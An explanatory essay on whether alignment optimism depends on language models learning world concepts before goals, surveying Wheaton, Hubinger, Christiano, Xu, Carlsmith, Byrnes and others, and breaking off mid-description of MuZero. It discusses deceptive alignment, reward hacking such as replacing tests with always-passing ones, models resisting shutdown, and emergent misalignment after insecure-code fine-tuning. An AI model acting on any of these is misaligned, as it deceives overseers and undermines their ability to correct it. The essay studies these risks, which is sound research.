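# Does optimism about AI that learns the world before its goals depend on today's training method?

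## The argument that language models learn about the world before they get goals

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers want. It is hard partly because a modern AI system's goals come out of training on examples and scores, and nobody writes them in by hand. Some researchers think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have an advantage because of the order of their training. A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about the world and about what people value. Developers train it towards goals only afterwards, so the goal they intend can attach to a concept the model already has. This hope depends on the order of training, and a developer could build powerful AI in a different order.

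### Two stages of training

Suppose a company wants a model that follows directions within ethical limits. This is the *intended goal*, the one the trainers want the model to pursue. For example, the model should help a job applicant write a cover letter but refuse to help the applicant forge a reference. Real companies aim at something similar. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls for helpfulness within a set of "hard constraints" and gives very high priority to accepting human oversight.

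The company starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the company runs it over a large part of the internet. Pretraining is a kind of *imitation learning*, learning to act by reproducing recorded behaviour, in this case human writing.

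Completing text well takes a lot of knowledge, even though Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) compares the product to a sophisticated autocomplete. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had a purely pretrained model continue a story about Linda, who wants a reference from David, an ex-colleague who secretly wants the same job. A plausible continuation requires some model of what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. A *world model* is what a system has learned about how its surroundings work, including people and what they value. By the end of pretraining, Anthropic's network has processed many passages about instructions, refusals, forgery and why people object to forgery.

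The pretrained model still only continues text, so the company turns it into an assistant through *fine-tuning*, later training that shapes its behaviour by examples or by reward. (Anthropic calls this whole stage post-training.) With examples, the model learns to reproduce good answers. With reward, it produces several answers, human reviewers rate them, and gradient descent makes the highly rated kind more likely. This second method is *reinforcement learning*, training in which actions that lead to a higher reward score become more likely. The *reward function* is the rule or program that computes the score, often a second network that predicts how reviewers would rate an answer. Some reinforcement learning systems also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or plan.

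The finished model's *objective* is the goal its behaviour is in fact directed at, which may differ from the intended goal. For example, reviewers may tend to give high ratings to answers that please the user. Pleasing the user is then a *proxy*, a goal that goes along with the intended one in training but can conflict with it later. The two call for the same reply in most conversations, but for different replies when the applicant asks for the forged reference. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the constitution, where it asks Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions out of good values, "and not merely because Anthropic has approved of this behavior". This is difficult to train for because reviewers rate behaviour, and two different objectives can produce the same behaviour for a long time.

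### The contrast with evolution

Natural selection is the standard example of a process that optimised hard for one thing and produced creatures that want other things. It favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, which biologists measure as inclusive genetic fitness, yet people use contraception and eat sweets. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky traces the mismatch to the order of events. For millions of years, animals learned from rewards, such as the taste of fat, that happened to go along with reproduction. When hominids began to reason about distant consequences, they reasoned about how to get the things that already felt rewarding. No human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Quintin Pope argues that selection therefore could not favour humans who valued it, because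 selection can only act on traits that vary, and no ancestral human could be more disposed than another to value a concept that none of them had. A pretrained language model, by contrast, already has the concept of following directions within ethical limits when the reward starts.

### Wheaton's argument

*Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment*, which David Wheaton published in February 2023 as DavidW (2023), bases its argument on the order of training. Wheaton does not rely on evolution, which he considers a poor analogy for gradient descent. In a longer version, he estimated a less than 1% chance that deceptive alignment would arise by default in transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society).

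*Deceptive alignment* means that a system behaves as intended in training only so that it can pursue a different objective later. Suppose the company's model actually aims to acquire computing power. It works out that the trainers would change it if they noticed this aim, so it writes cover letters and refuses forgeries until nobody is checking. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger analyses how training might produce such a model. He points out that during training nobody could tell it by its behaviour from a model that sincerely does the right thing.

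Wheaton lists four properties that a model needs before it can deceive in this way:

- It has a goal about the outside world.
- The goal reaches beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that trainers score as a unit. Otherwise the model has nothing to wait for.
- It grasps the intended goal, or it could not act it out.
- It has situational awareness: it represents the fact that it is a model in training, and that its behaviour now affects how training will change it.

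Pretraining gives a model a grasp of the intended goal, which is one of the ingredients of deception. Wheaton claims that this grasp does no harm if the model acquires it early enough.

He then argues that pretraining should supply it without the long-term goal. Each predicted token is scored separately, and the model's guess at one token doesn't affect the score for the next, so a network gains nothing by predicting worse now to do better later. A goal with a slightly longer horizon would compete with predicting the next token, and gradient descent should push against it.

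Wheaton's case against situational awareness in pretraining is weaker. He says most web pages contain no hint that a network is learning from them, so situational awareness would not help to predict them. One reader replied that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, probably already had the relevant facts about gradient descent. Wheaton granted that the basic concepts would be present but said that a model would probably need further training before it could apply them to itself. His claim is harder to defend for newer models. For instance, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned AI's aim. They think it extremely implausible that later training would have encouraged that goal, and trace it to stories in the pretraining text. The completion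 suggests that pretraining text supplies the idea of a scheming AI as well as that of a helpful one, though it is not evidence that the model really has a hidden goal. Wheaton's argument does not depend on this premise, since deception needs all four properties and he relies mainly on the absence of a long-term goal.

When fine-tuning begins, the model has no settled goal, but it already represents what it means to follow directions and what people consider unethical. Gradient descent makes whatever small changes most improve the score on the current batch of examples. Making behaviour depend on an existing concept improves the score immediately. Building and keeping a separate proxy for the intended goal would take extra work and would score worse wherever the two differed. Developers can also state the goal plainly in the prompt from the start of fine-tuning.

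The model's concept of the intended goal need not be perfect. Suppose the model's objective is its own idea of following directions ethically, and that idea is wrong about, for example, what counts as forgery. The model has no second, more accurate idea it could use to conceal the error, so it makes the mistake, gets a low score, and gradient descent corrects the idea. A model with the same flawed idea whose objective is to make paperclips has separate concepts of its own objective and the trainers' goal, and it can use the second to protect the first. Its concept of the trainers' goal can also improve without changing its objective. For Wheaton, the test is whether the objective *is* the model's best idea of the intended goal. A critic asked how much understanding that takes, since a crude early idea might become a fixed objective before the model refines it, and the result would be a proxy.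 Wheaton answers that the objective draws on the world model's concepts and improves as they improve. This is plausible, but he supports it by reasoning about network layers, not by measurement.

### Cases that tell goal and proxy apart

This argument depends on training cases, such as the request for a forged reference, in which a model pursuing the intended goal would act differently from one pursuing a proxy. Wheaton calls these cases "differential adversarial examples" and thinks they must exist for deceptive alignment to happen as described. A deceptive model changes its behaviour to avoid correction, so in some training situations its own objective would otherwise have led it to act differently. Without such situations, the proxy would have to match the intended goal across a large and varied training set, and Wheaton finds it hard to imagine a proxy that could.

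That is a fair reply to someone who already believes in the deceptive model. But trainers must still include enough of these cases, early enough, and score them correctly, which a definition cannot guarantee.

A more basic objection is that a system can represent a goal without being directed at it, and the answer to this also depends on the training cases. Our ancestors knew what grandchildren were, and having grandchildren tracks genetic fitness far better than eating sugar does, yet people did not evolve to plan their lives mainly around grandchildren. So a concept can be available for a very long time without becoming the objective. The important factor seems to be how directly the training process can connect the concept to behaviour. Natural selection acts on genes, which specify a learning process, which then shapes what a person thinks. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the thinking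 itself, as Pope notes. This difference favours language models, but only if some training case penalises a failure to connect the concept to behaviour.

Research on current models partly supports this argument. Marks and colleagues collect evidence that fine-tuning largely reuses what pretraining built. When researchers fit tools to a pretrained model to break its internal activity into recognisable features, those tools usually still work after the model is fine-tuned. A direction in the network's activity that marks out the helpful assistant character also exists before fine-tuning, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues caution that the reused features may just be the ones current tools can detect, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

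Fine-tuning can also reuse bad concepts. In one family of experiments they review, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the model began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls this change also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad change did not appear. Fine-tuning did reuse a concept the model already had, much as Wheaton expects, but which concept it reused depended on what the examples implied.

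Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in its own models. The Claude 4 models were the first it assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment found "agentic misalignment", harmful conduct by a model working as an autonomous agent. At first the company did not know the cause. Changes to its safety training have brought substantial improvement since Claude Opus 4.5. These failures are not deceptive alignment in Wheaton's sense, so they do not change his figure. But they are evidence against the looser, more popular idea that a model which understands ethics will be ethical after fine-tuning.

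### Three orders

Wheaton distinguishes three sequences in which a model might come by its understanding and its objective.

In the *favourable order*, the system understands the intended goal before it acquires an objective of its own. He expects language models to develop in this order, and everything above describes this case.

A system might also come to understand the intended goal while it is becoming goal-directed. Wheaton considers deceptive alignment unlikely in this case too. As long as training includes cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, gradient descent should push the system's partly formed objective towards its partly formed concept of that goal, with no established proxy to displace. This claim broadens the argument considerably, because if it holds, a system could be fairly safe without any pretraining. Summaries of the argument as "pretraining makes alignment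 easier" tend to omit it. Wheaton gives it a few sentences and no experiment, so it is better treated as a conjecture than as a result.

The danger arises when a model acquires a goal before it has any idea of the one its trainers intend, because the best goal available to it at that point is a proxy. When it later learns what the trainers want, it learns this as a fact about them, separate from what it is pursuing. The paperclip model is in this position, and so are human beings, according to Yudkowsky.

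Even here, Wheaton thinks the bad outcome requires a proxy objective that both forms early and reaches beyond the current episode. A proxy limited to the current episode gives the model no reason to deceive anyone. If the model comes to understand the intended goal while its horizon is still short, training cases that distinguish that goal from the proxy will keep correcting the objective. He expects the horizon to stay short for a long time, because gradient descent improves performance on the current batch and has no way to favour gains in episodes outside it. Training a goal that spans years would seem to need feedback over years. The reader who brought up GPT-3 also objected that competition will push developers to build systems with long-term aims. Wheaton agreed, but replied that they would surely begin by rewarding a pretrained model on short tasks.

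### Does pretraining leave a goal behind?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, objected in the comments that Wheaton was looking for the danger in the wrong stage. Christiano wrote that if a model is deceptively aligned after fine-tuning, it was most likely already deceptively aligned during pretraining. He argued that predicting ordinary text well and predicting fine-tuning text well are similar aims, so a model with the first should easily adopt the second. Starting to do well at fine-tuning only as a means to something else would be a much bigger change, and he saw no reason why it should be more likely during fine-tuning than during pretraining.

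Wheaton asked why a model would develop long-term goals in pretraining. Christiano answered that such goals lead to good predictions. A model with a goal for the distant future has a reason to predict well now, because doing so keeps training from changing it. Such a model is plausibly simpler than one that does the intended thing for its own sake, and gradient descent might find it for that reason.

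Wheaton replied that a model that knew its situation would expect a vast amount of further pretraining, then close oversight through much of fine-tuning, so only a very distant goal would make the wait worthwhile. Gradient descent makes tiny adjustments, and a slightly longer horizon would immediately reduce accuracy without making deception useful, so training would not push the model toward such a goal. He added that a model that understood its own situation would surely also understand the far simpler fact that its task is to predict the next token, and could just be directed at that.

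This side of the exchange seems to me the stronger one when goals grow gradually, but it has little bearing on cases where a model acquires long-term goals suddenly or as a by-product of something else. Christiano thought he might share many of Wheaton's doubts about deception first appearing in fine-tuning, and he expected experiments to settle the matter.

Mark Xu had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same order of training two years earlier, in *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* (2021). Xu argues that if pretraining produces a model whose objective is to predict text, fine-tuning starts with a capable system that has the wrong objective and already knows a lot about what humans approve of. Using that knowledge to pursue the existing objective is easier than replacing the objective, so the model learns to act as if it had the intended one. In Wheaton's terms, Xu treats pretraining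 as a case of proxy first.

A comment under Xu's post disputes the supposition. When a language model writes, it has no true next token to match, so it is unclear what aiming at accurate prediction would mean. On this view, gradient descent has produced a set of heuristics that matches the pattern of human text without having an objective. Xu had said that the argument would not apply to such a model, and had left open that pretraining might help alignment on balance. The disagreement with Wheaton is therefore about whether a pretrained model already has a goal. Marks and colleagues lean towards Wheaton's side, since they see the pretrained network as something like an author who can write many characters, but they are unsure whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour belongs to the character.

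### What Wheaton assumes and leaves out

Wheaton assumes that transformative AI will come from machine learning of roughly the present kind, that it will involve substantial pretraining, and that at least part of its later training will use human feedback on varied tasks. He makes the first assumption because attempts to build powerful AI without machine learning have disappointed, and because it is hard to see how anyone could tune trillions of parameters except by small local steps. He does not expect developers to give up pretraining, because language is too complicated to model from scratch. He assumes some human feedback because a system that must take instructions needs some training in following them. He accepts that a shift away from machine learning would undo most of his argument, although the order in which the four properties appear would still matter. He also expects training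 that continues after release to push in the same direction as training before it.

He acknowledges that the argument for the favourable order covers only fields with large amounts of pretraining data, and that AI that operates robots "may not work this way". Well-aligned language models could still help indirectly, he argues, by assisting research on aligning robots. A general system that contains a language component would also be easier to align if that component were already aligned.

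The argument's largest omission is systems that pursue reward itself, which Wheaton calls direct reward optimizers and deliberately sets aside. Such a system cannot be deceptively aligned by his definition, because scoring well in training is already its goal, but it can still lie. Human reviewers sometimes reward a falsehood or penalise an unwelcome truth, and where those errors follow a pattern, "whatever gets a high rating" fits the scores better than "follow directions within ethical limits" does. A model that has learned about the world from the internet before it gets goals has both concepts, so gradient descent can attach its behaviour to either. Wheaton's figure of under 1% does not cover direct reward optimizers, which he names among the problems that should get more attention if he is right about deception.

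## Which features of today's training the argument relies on

Wheaton's argument is mainly about the order of learning, but language models have other features that could explain why today's chatbots mostly behave well, and optimists differ over which one matters. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts more weight on the human concepts in the training text. Quintin Pope similarly argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that training on human writing makes AI systems more like humans. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would function like a brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that language models are mostly nice because they copy people and because later training changes them little. He is very pessimistic about future AI because he expects it to lose both advantages.

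Language models have all of these features, so their good behaviour alone can't show which one is responsible. Another kind of system might have only some of them. For example, a chess program might first learn to predict human players' moves and then learn from winning and losing. It starts by copying people, but its data contain almost nothing about human values. For each feature, the table lists a question to ask about any system.

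| Feature | Question to ask | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Does the system represent the intended goal, as distinct from likely proxies, before its behaviour is directed at any objective? | Wheaton, and partly Carlsmith |
| Human concepts | Does the system need concepts such as honesty or harm to do well on its training data? | Carlsmith, Pope |
| Imitation | Does a record of a person doing something make the system likelier to do it in the same situation, without any reward? | Byrnes |
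| Goals in words | Can trainers change what the system pursues by describing the goal in ordinary language? | Wheaton |
| Light reward training | Was the finished system's behaviour already fairly likely before reward training began? | Byrnes |

### Does the order of training leave a trace?

The order in which a model learns things can matter only if the finished model depends on the path its training took. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define *path dependence* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can produce models that behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, and the order of learning affects the result. When it is low, similar training runs produce much the same model, which is roughly the simplest one that fits the data.

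Hubinger reviews mixed evidence on path dependence in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times on the same data, and some copies handled new kinds of examples very differently from others. Reinforcement learning is especially erratic, since one run can succeed while another with the same setup learns almost nothing. On the other hand, a small network learning arithmetic may perform poorly for a long time and then settle on an exact algorithm, which researchers call grokking. Its poor early performance seems to make no difference to the final result. Another group compared gradient descent with drawing networks at random and keeping those that fit the data, and found that both procedures reach particular solutions with similar probabilities. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought that high path dependence,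 or something in between, was also plausible.

A more recent conference abstract, *Same features, different encodings* (2025), describes networks that learned three simple tasks, including reading handwritten digits, both by steady improvement and by grokking. The title suggests that the way a network learns affects how it stores what it learns more than what it learns. But none of the tasks involves anything like a goal, so this is weak evidence about whether a system's objective depends on how the system learned.

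### Why Hubinger expects deception on either view

Hubinger's analysis assumes very thorough training. In a simple video game called CoinRun, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right when it was supposed to get the coin. Trainers can fix this by moving the coin. Hubinger supposes that they find and fix so many cases of this sort that only a model with a full understanding of what they want can score well. Three kinds of model would then do equally well in training:

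- An *internally aligned* model has the trainers' goal built in.
- A *corrigibly aligned* model aims at whatever the trainers want, and consults its world model to find out what that is.
- A *deceptively aligned* model wants something else and plays along.

He compares them to people who follow the Bible. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible requires, and Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but obeys because he is afraid of hell.

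If path dependence is high, a model can become internally aligned only by perfecting its proxies before it learns that it is in training. Hubinger considers this very unlikely, because improving a proxy soon stops raising the model's score. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, a model whose goal is to go right scores as well as one whose goal is to get the coin. On hard tasks, better knowledge of the world helps more than a better proxy, because it is easy to find something that correlates with the goal but hard to work out how to achieve the goal. So he guesses that if either proxies or world modelling improves faster, it will be world modelling. He points out that developers already spend far more computing power on pretraining, which is mostly world modelling, than on fine-tuning, which mostly improves proxies.

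This is close to Wheaton's favourable order, but Hubinger draws the opposite conclusion. At this point the world model contains a better account of what the trainers want than the proxies do, so gradient descent can raise the score by connecting that account to behaviour. It could replace the proxies with a pointer to the account, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. Hubinger thinks getting the pointer right would take many steps. A newly hatched duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a person. A model could similarly end up pointing at what one particular manager says or what is stored on one particular computer. Each such error lowers its score.

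Gradient descent could also keep the proxies but extend them into the distant future. A model that wants coins forever, and understands that it is in training, has a reason to do exactly what the trainers want for now. Its score immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. After that, gradient descent puts almost no pressure on what the model wants, because a deceptive model scores the same whether it wants coins or stamps.

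Wheaton and Hubinger disagree here partly because they start from different models. Hubinger's model has already picked up many proxies, while Wheaton's comes out of pretraining with no settled goal whose horizon could be extended. Hubinger also treats the extension as one short, simple change, while Wheaton thinks gradient descent would have to make it gradually and the model would score worse along the way. Hubinger's guess about pretraining itself supports Wheaton's view. He expected pretrained language models to keep doing just world modelling, since prediction is a simple objective that a model can easily get right. He thought this could change once developers trained for something as complicated as human approval. Anyone checking whether a system learned the world before its goals therefore has to look for crude proxies as well as settled goals.

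If path dependence is low, this sequence of events is irrelevant, and the outcome depends on how much information it takes to specify each kind of model and how much computation the model needs. Hubinger assumes that all three kinds would have the same world model and planning machinery, so they differ in complexity only in their objectives. An internally aligned model has to contain the trainers' entire goal, and a corrigibly aligned one has to contain an accurate pointer to it. A deceptive model needs only some long-term goal, which can be the simplest available. A more complicated trainers' goal therefore increases the information needed to specify an aligned model but not a deceptive one.

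Deception takes extra computation, since the model has to work out that cooperating now will serve its goal later. A training process that favoured fast models would therefore help prevent it. But Hubinger expects developers to move away from this preference, because networks that are only just large enough to fit their training data tend to do worst on new data.

The weak point in this calculation is how much complexity the pointer adds. A goal about paperclips also has to refer to something in the world model, so the deceptive model is simpler only to the extent that paperclips are easier to point to than what the trainers want. This difference might be small for a system that already has a good concept of following directions within ethical limits. Hubinger gives no figure for it. He describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", and says that 10 bits might be easy to make up,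 while 10,000 could require a fundamentally different way of training. He also expects real systems to be a messy mixture of his three kinds.

If path dependence is low, the argument from order fails, but optimism could be right for other reasons. The pretraining text would still matter as part of the data the finished model must fit, but developers could mix it with the reward training from the start and get much the same model. Experiments that put values into pretraining bear on whether order matters. The degree of path dependence may also differ between training methods. A system that learns by reward partly determines its own training data, because its actions affect what it sees next. A chance event early in its training could therefore have larger effects than it would in a model trained on a fixed collection of text.

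### Human concepts in the data

Low path dependence would weaken Carlsmith's case less, because his case relies on what a model learns as well as when it learns it. To predict human text, a language model has to learn early what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives, though he grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. In support, he mentions that researchers who look inside models often find representations that humans can recognise, though recognisable ones are also the easiest to find. Fairly basic fine-tuning has also produced good behaviour in situations that differ somewhat from those in training.

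Carlsmith adds that people often count the evidence selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users, and many observers took this as a sign that alignment is hard. He says that anyone who treats such incidents as evidence should also count how few there have been as evidence. When models do deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to do it for reasons that a person can follow, such as finishing the task. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a very strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

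In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider the suggestion that human training data would make an AI care more about human concepts. Their reply begins "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the situation to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically likelier to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare but still won't produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human concepts may get tangled up in whatever drives an AI, but they think that caring about the right things in exactly the right way is a very small target.

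*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* also argues that predicting friendly people does not require becoming friendly, just as one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. It compares a language model to someone shut in a box who has to learn, from trillions of examples, to predict conversations between two utterly alien creatures. That person would need intelligence to succeed, but would not need any fellow feeling for the aliens.

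Their explanation of human kindness makes abundant data look like a disadvantage. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and natural selection had to build a whole brain from it, which left no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people really care about their friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly and can store a vast range of conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to find this simple solution. This is a good reason to doubt that copying the conditions of human evolution would produce kind AI, but it is less clearly a reason to doubt Carlsmith, who is talking about concepts the model has already learned from people.

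Much of the disagreement is about how accurate the result has to be. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI's long-term values are even slightly wrong and it optimises the world for them extremely hard, the outcome will be roughly worthless to humans. He also finds it plausible that current models have rather alien motives. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely, and a system with odd motives can do that as long as it rejects dangerous options in the situations it actually meets. He compares such a system to an image classifier, which may be reliable enough to use even though people can construct pictures that fool it and wouldn't fool a human.

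This lower standard could apply to an AI built by any method, with or without human text. Carlsmith's confidence that developers can meet it applies less well to other methods, because it rests largely on how well today's language models behave in new situations. He also says that relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives would be extremely dangerous, and that if developers have to try it, they should move to something better as quickly as possible.

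### Copying what people do

The comparison with drunkenness assumes that predicting and acting are separate, as they are for people. Byrnes argues that pretraining merges them. If the next letter in a text is "a", gradient descent makes the network more likely to predict "a" in that context. Because the network's prediction is also its output, it becomes more likely to write "a" there. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

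A human brain has no comparable mechanism. Listening to a conversation makes someone better at predicting sounds, but to speak they have to send commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat, and predictions of sounds do not convert straightforwardly into those commands. People do imitate one another, but Byrnes says that they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that such wants ultimately come from the brain's reward signals. For example, a teenager is more likely to try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend take it up, and less likely to after seeing a despised classmate do so.

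Imitation is therefore a different feature from having human concepts in the data. A person without any social instincts who watched a man queue for ice cream would learn what the man wants, that queueing gets it, and that nobody minds, but would have no reason to join the queue without already wanting ice cream. A system could likewise learn what people value and how they feel from any amount of text or video, and treat it all as information for its own plans, as hunters use what they know about an animal's mind to kill it.

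Byrnes restates the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If an AI does something impressive, there must be an explanation for how it found the right actions, since random ones would almost never work. It may have searched for actions that achieve its goals. Byrnes thinks such a search is ruthless by default, because it looks for whatever works. Or the AI may have copied what skilled people do, in which case it also copies their restraint. People who act kindly in internet text are usually not waiting for a chance to betray someone, so a model that continues such text is usually not imitating someone who is.

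Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky wrongly pictures prediction as it works in humans, who expect something and then decide separately what to do about it. A pretrained language model continuing a drunk man's speech just produces drunken speech. This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't rule out that the network also has an aim of its own, which Christiano and Xu thought possible and Wheaton doubted.

Models also copy people imperfectly. Users can find prompts that make them behave in ways no ordinary person would, and Byrnes cites the Bing chatbot's death threats as another failure to generalise as a human would. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data, not a record of how anyone behaved. Byrnes still thinks imitation is the right starting point for explaining what language models can do.

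### Goals in words

Wheaton notes that developers can tell a language model what they want from the start of fine-tuning. The older way to give an AI a goal is to write a reward function, a program that rewards the system for what the program measures. One such system, PlayFun, paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can replace them with tests that always pass.

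Byrnes quotes the writer Matthew Barnett, who observed that GPT-4 generally does what he intends and not just what he literally asks. Barnett takes this as evidence that getting human values across to an AI is easier than some pessimists had suggested. Byrnes agrees that current language models behave this way but attributes it to imitation, which brings human-like habits and desires along with human-like behaviour. Doing what a request intends is presumably one of those habits. If so, giving an AI goals in words may not be a feature separate from imitation. A system that understood English but did not imitate people would learn what its user wants from the instruction "act in my long-term interest", but it would still need a reason to do it.

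Developers use human feedback to train a network to recognise good behaviour, then use that network as the reward function for a language model. Byrnes thinks this works only because the training is gentle, so it may not work for other kinds of AI. If developers train a language model too hard to score well, it produces high-scoring nonsense, such as the same word over and over. They prevent this with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model, which helps because the pretrained model is already capable. A system that has learned nothing by imitation has no capable starting point to stay close to, and would need much stronger training to do anything at all. Byrnes also argues that a reward network which judges only behaviour cannot distinguish a system that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught.

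### How much does reward training change?

Byrnes uses invented figures to show how much of a language model's ability comes from pretraining. In this example, a model with random parameters has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing a difficult mathematical proof correctly. This rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics and programming.

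One can compare these steps by counting how many times each doubles the probability. Each doubling is one bit, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probability after the step to the probability before it.

| Stage | Probability afterwards | Increase | Bits | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷-fold | 156.1 | 95% |
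| Feedback | 1% | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2% |
| Checkable tasks | 30% | 30-fold | 4.9 | 3% |

Byrnes's rule of thumb is that imitation accounts for 99% of a current model's competent behaviour. His example gives about 95%, but the share depends mostly on the length of the answer. If a random network chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the example's starting chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ corresponds to a proof of only ten tokens. A 500-token proof would start at a chance of 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, and if the later percentages stayed the same, pretraining would supply 99.9% of the bits. Many of those bits go into producing readable language and notation, which a model needs whatever its goals are.

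The few bits added after pretraining can matter a great deal. In the example, feedback and checkable tasks together add 8.2 bits, which turns a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. If a pretrained model would cheat in some situation once in a thousand attempts, 8.2 bits towards cheating would raise that rate to 30%. So the calculation supports Byrnes's view that reward training mainly selects among behaviours the model already has, but it gives no assurance about which behaviours get selected.

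Byrnes's second reason for thinking that reward training is light is that it seems to change the parameters much less than pretraining does. Training on feedback uses far less computing power than pretraining does. Training on checkable tasks uses more than training on feedback, but he believes that most of it goes into generating attempts and relatively little into updating the model. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he cites three papers from 2025 that play down the role of this training. One reader replied that developers keep increasing the proportion of reinforcement learning, so earlier results may soon stop being relevant. Byrnes had already said in the earlier essay that his rule might fail if this training grew enough, and that concern about deception should then grow with it.

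Byrnes explains the danger by dividing a pretrained model's possible behaviour into three parts: niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness and incoherence. Training on feedback removes most of the rudeness and incoherence. The two sorts of niceness look the same during this training, so their ratio stays as it was in human text, where the lasting sort is much more common. Training on checkable tasks rewards success however it is achieved, and he expects this to increase the share of behaviour that would turn into betrayal. His diagram of this is a guess, based partly on reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

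Other researchers also trace much of the problem to reward training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recalls his estimates from the beginning of 2024 for three ways alignment could go catastrophically wrong. He gave 5–10% to larger pretrained models becoming misaligned on their own, 10–15% to reinforcement learning accidentally selecting a misaligned persona, and 20–25% to large amounts of reinforcement learning that rewards results on long tasks in the world. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes the misbehaviour of current models mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, particularly on tasks whose results are hard to check. Its author doesn't think these models have coherent misaligned goals, but thinks the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

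Both assessments concern models that have already learned to imitate a great deal of human behaviour when reward training begins. If a system starts reward training with random parameters instead, reward has to supply all the bits, because there was no pretraining.

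## Agents trained by reward from random weights

Reward can supply all of an agent's training signal, at least in board games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. Some researchers want to build general AI in a similar way. Such a system would have no pretrained concept of the intended goal, so its objective would depend on what reward training teaches it and in what order.

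### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The network starts with random parameters, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

The program chooses each move by running a search. It simulates sequences of moves, using the rules to work out each resulting position and the network to decide which moves to explore and how good the positions are. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a version that runs 800 simulations for each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, for example by showing that a tempting capture would let the opponent give checkmate.

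The program plays against itself and stores the games. Gradient descent then moves the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its value estimate closer to the result of the game. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. Even random games sometimes end in checkmate, so the value function has some signal at the start. The search also provides a target for the move probabilities in every stored position, which is much more feedback than a single win or loss.

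AlphaZero's developers gave it part of its world model by programming in the rules of each game. Nobody can do that for a hospital or a software company, so a general agent would have to learn the rules itself.

### A world model that serves the objective

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, does learn its own rules. It has three parts:

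- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the board or the screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

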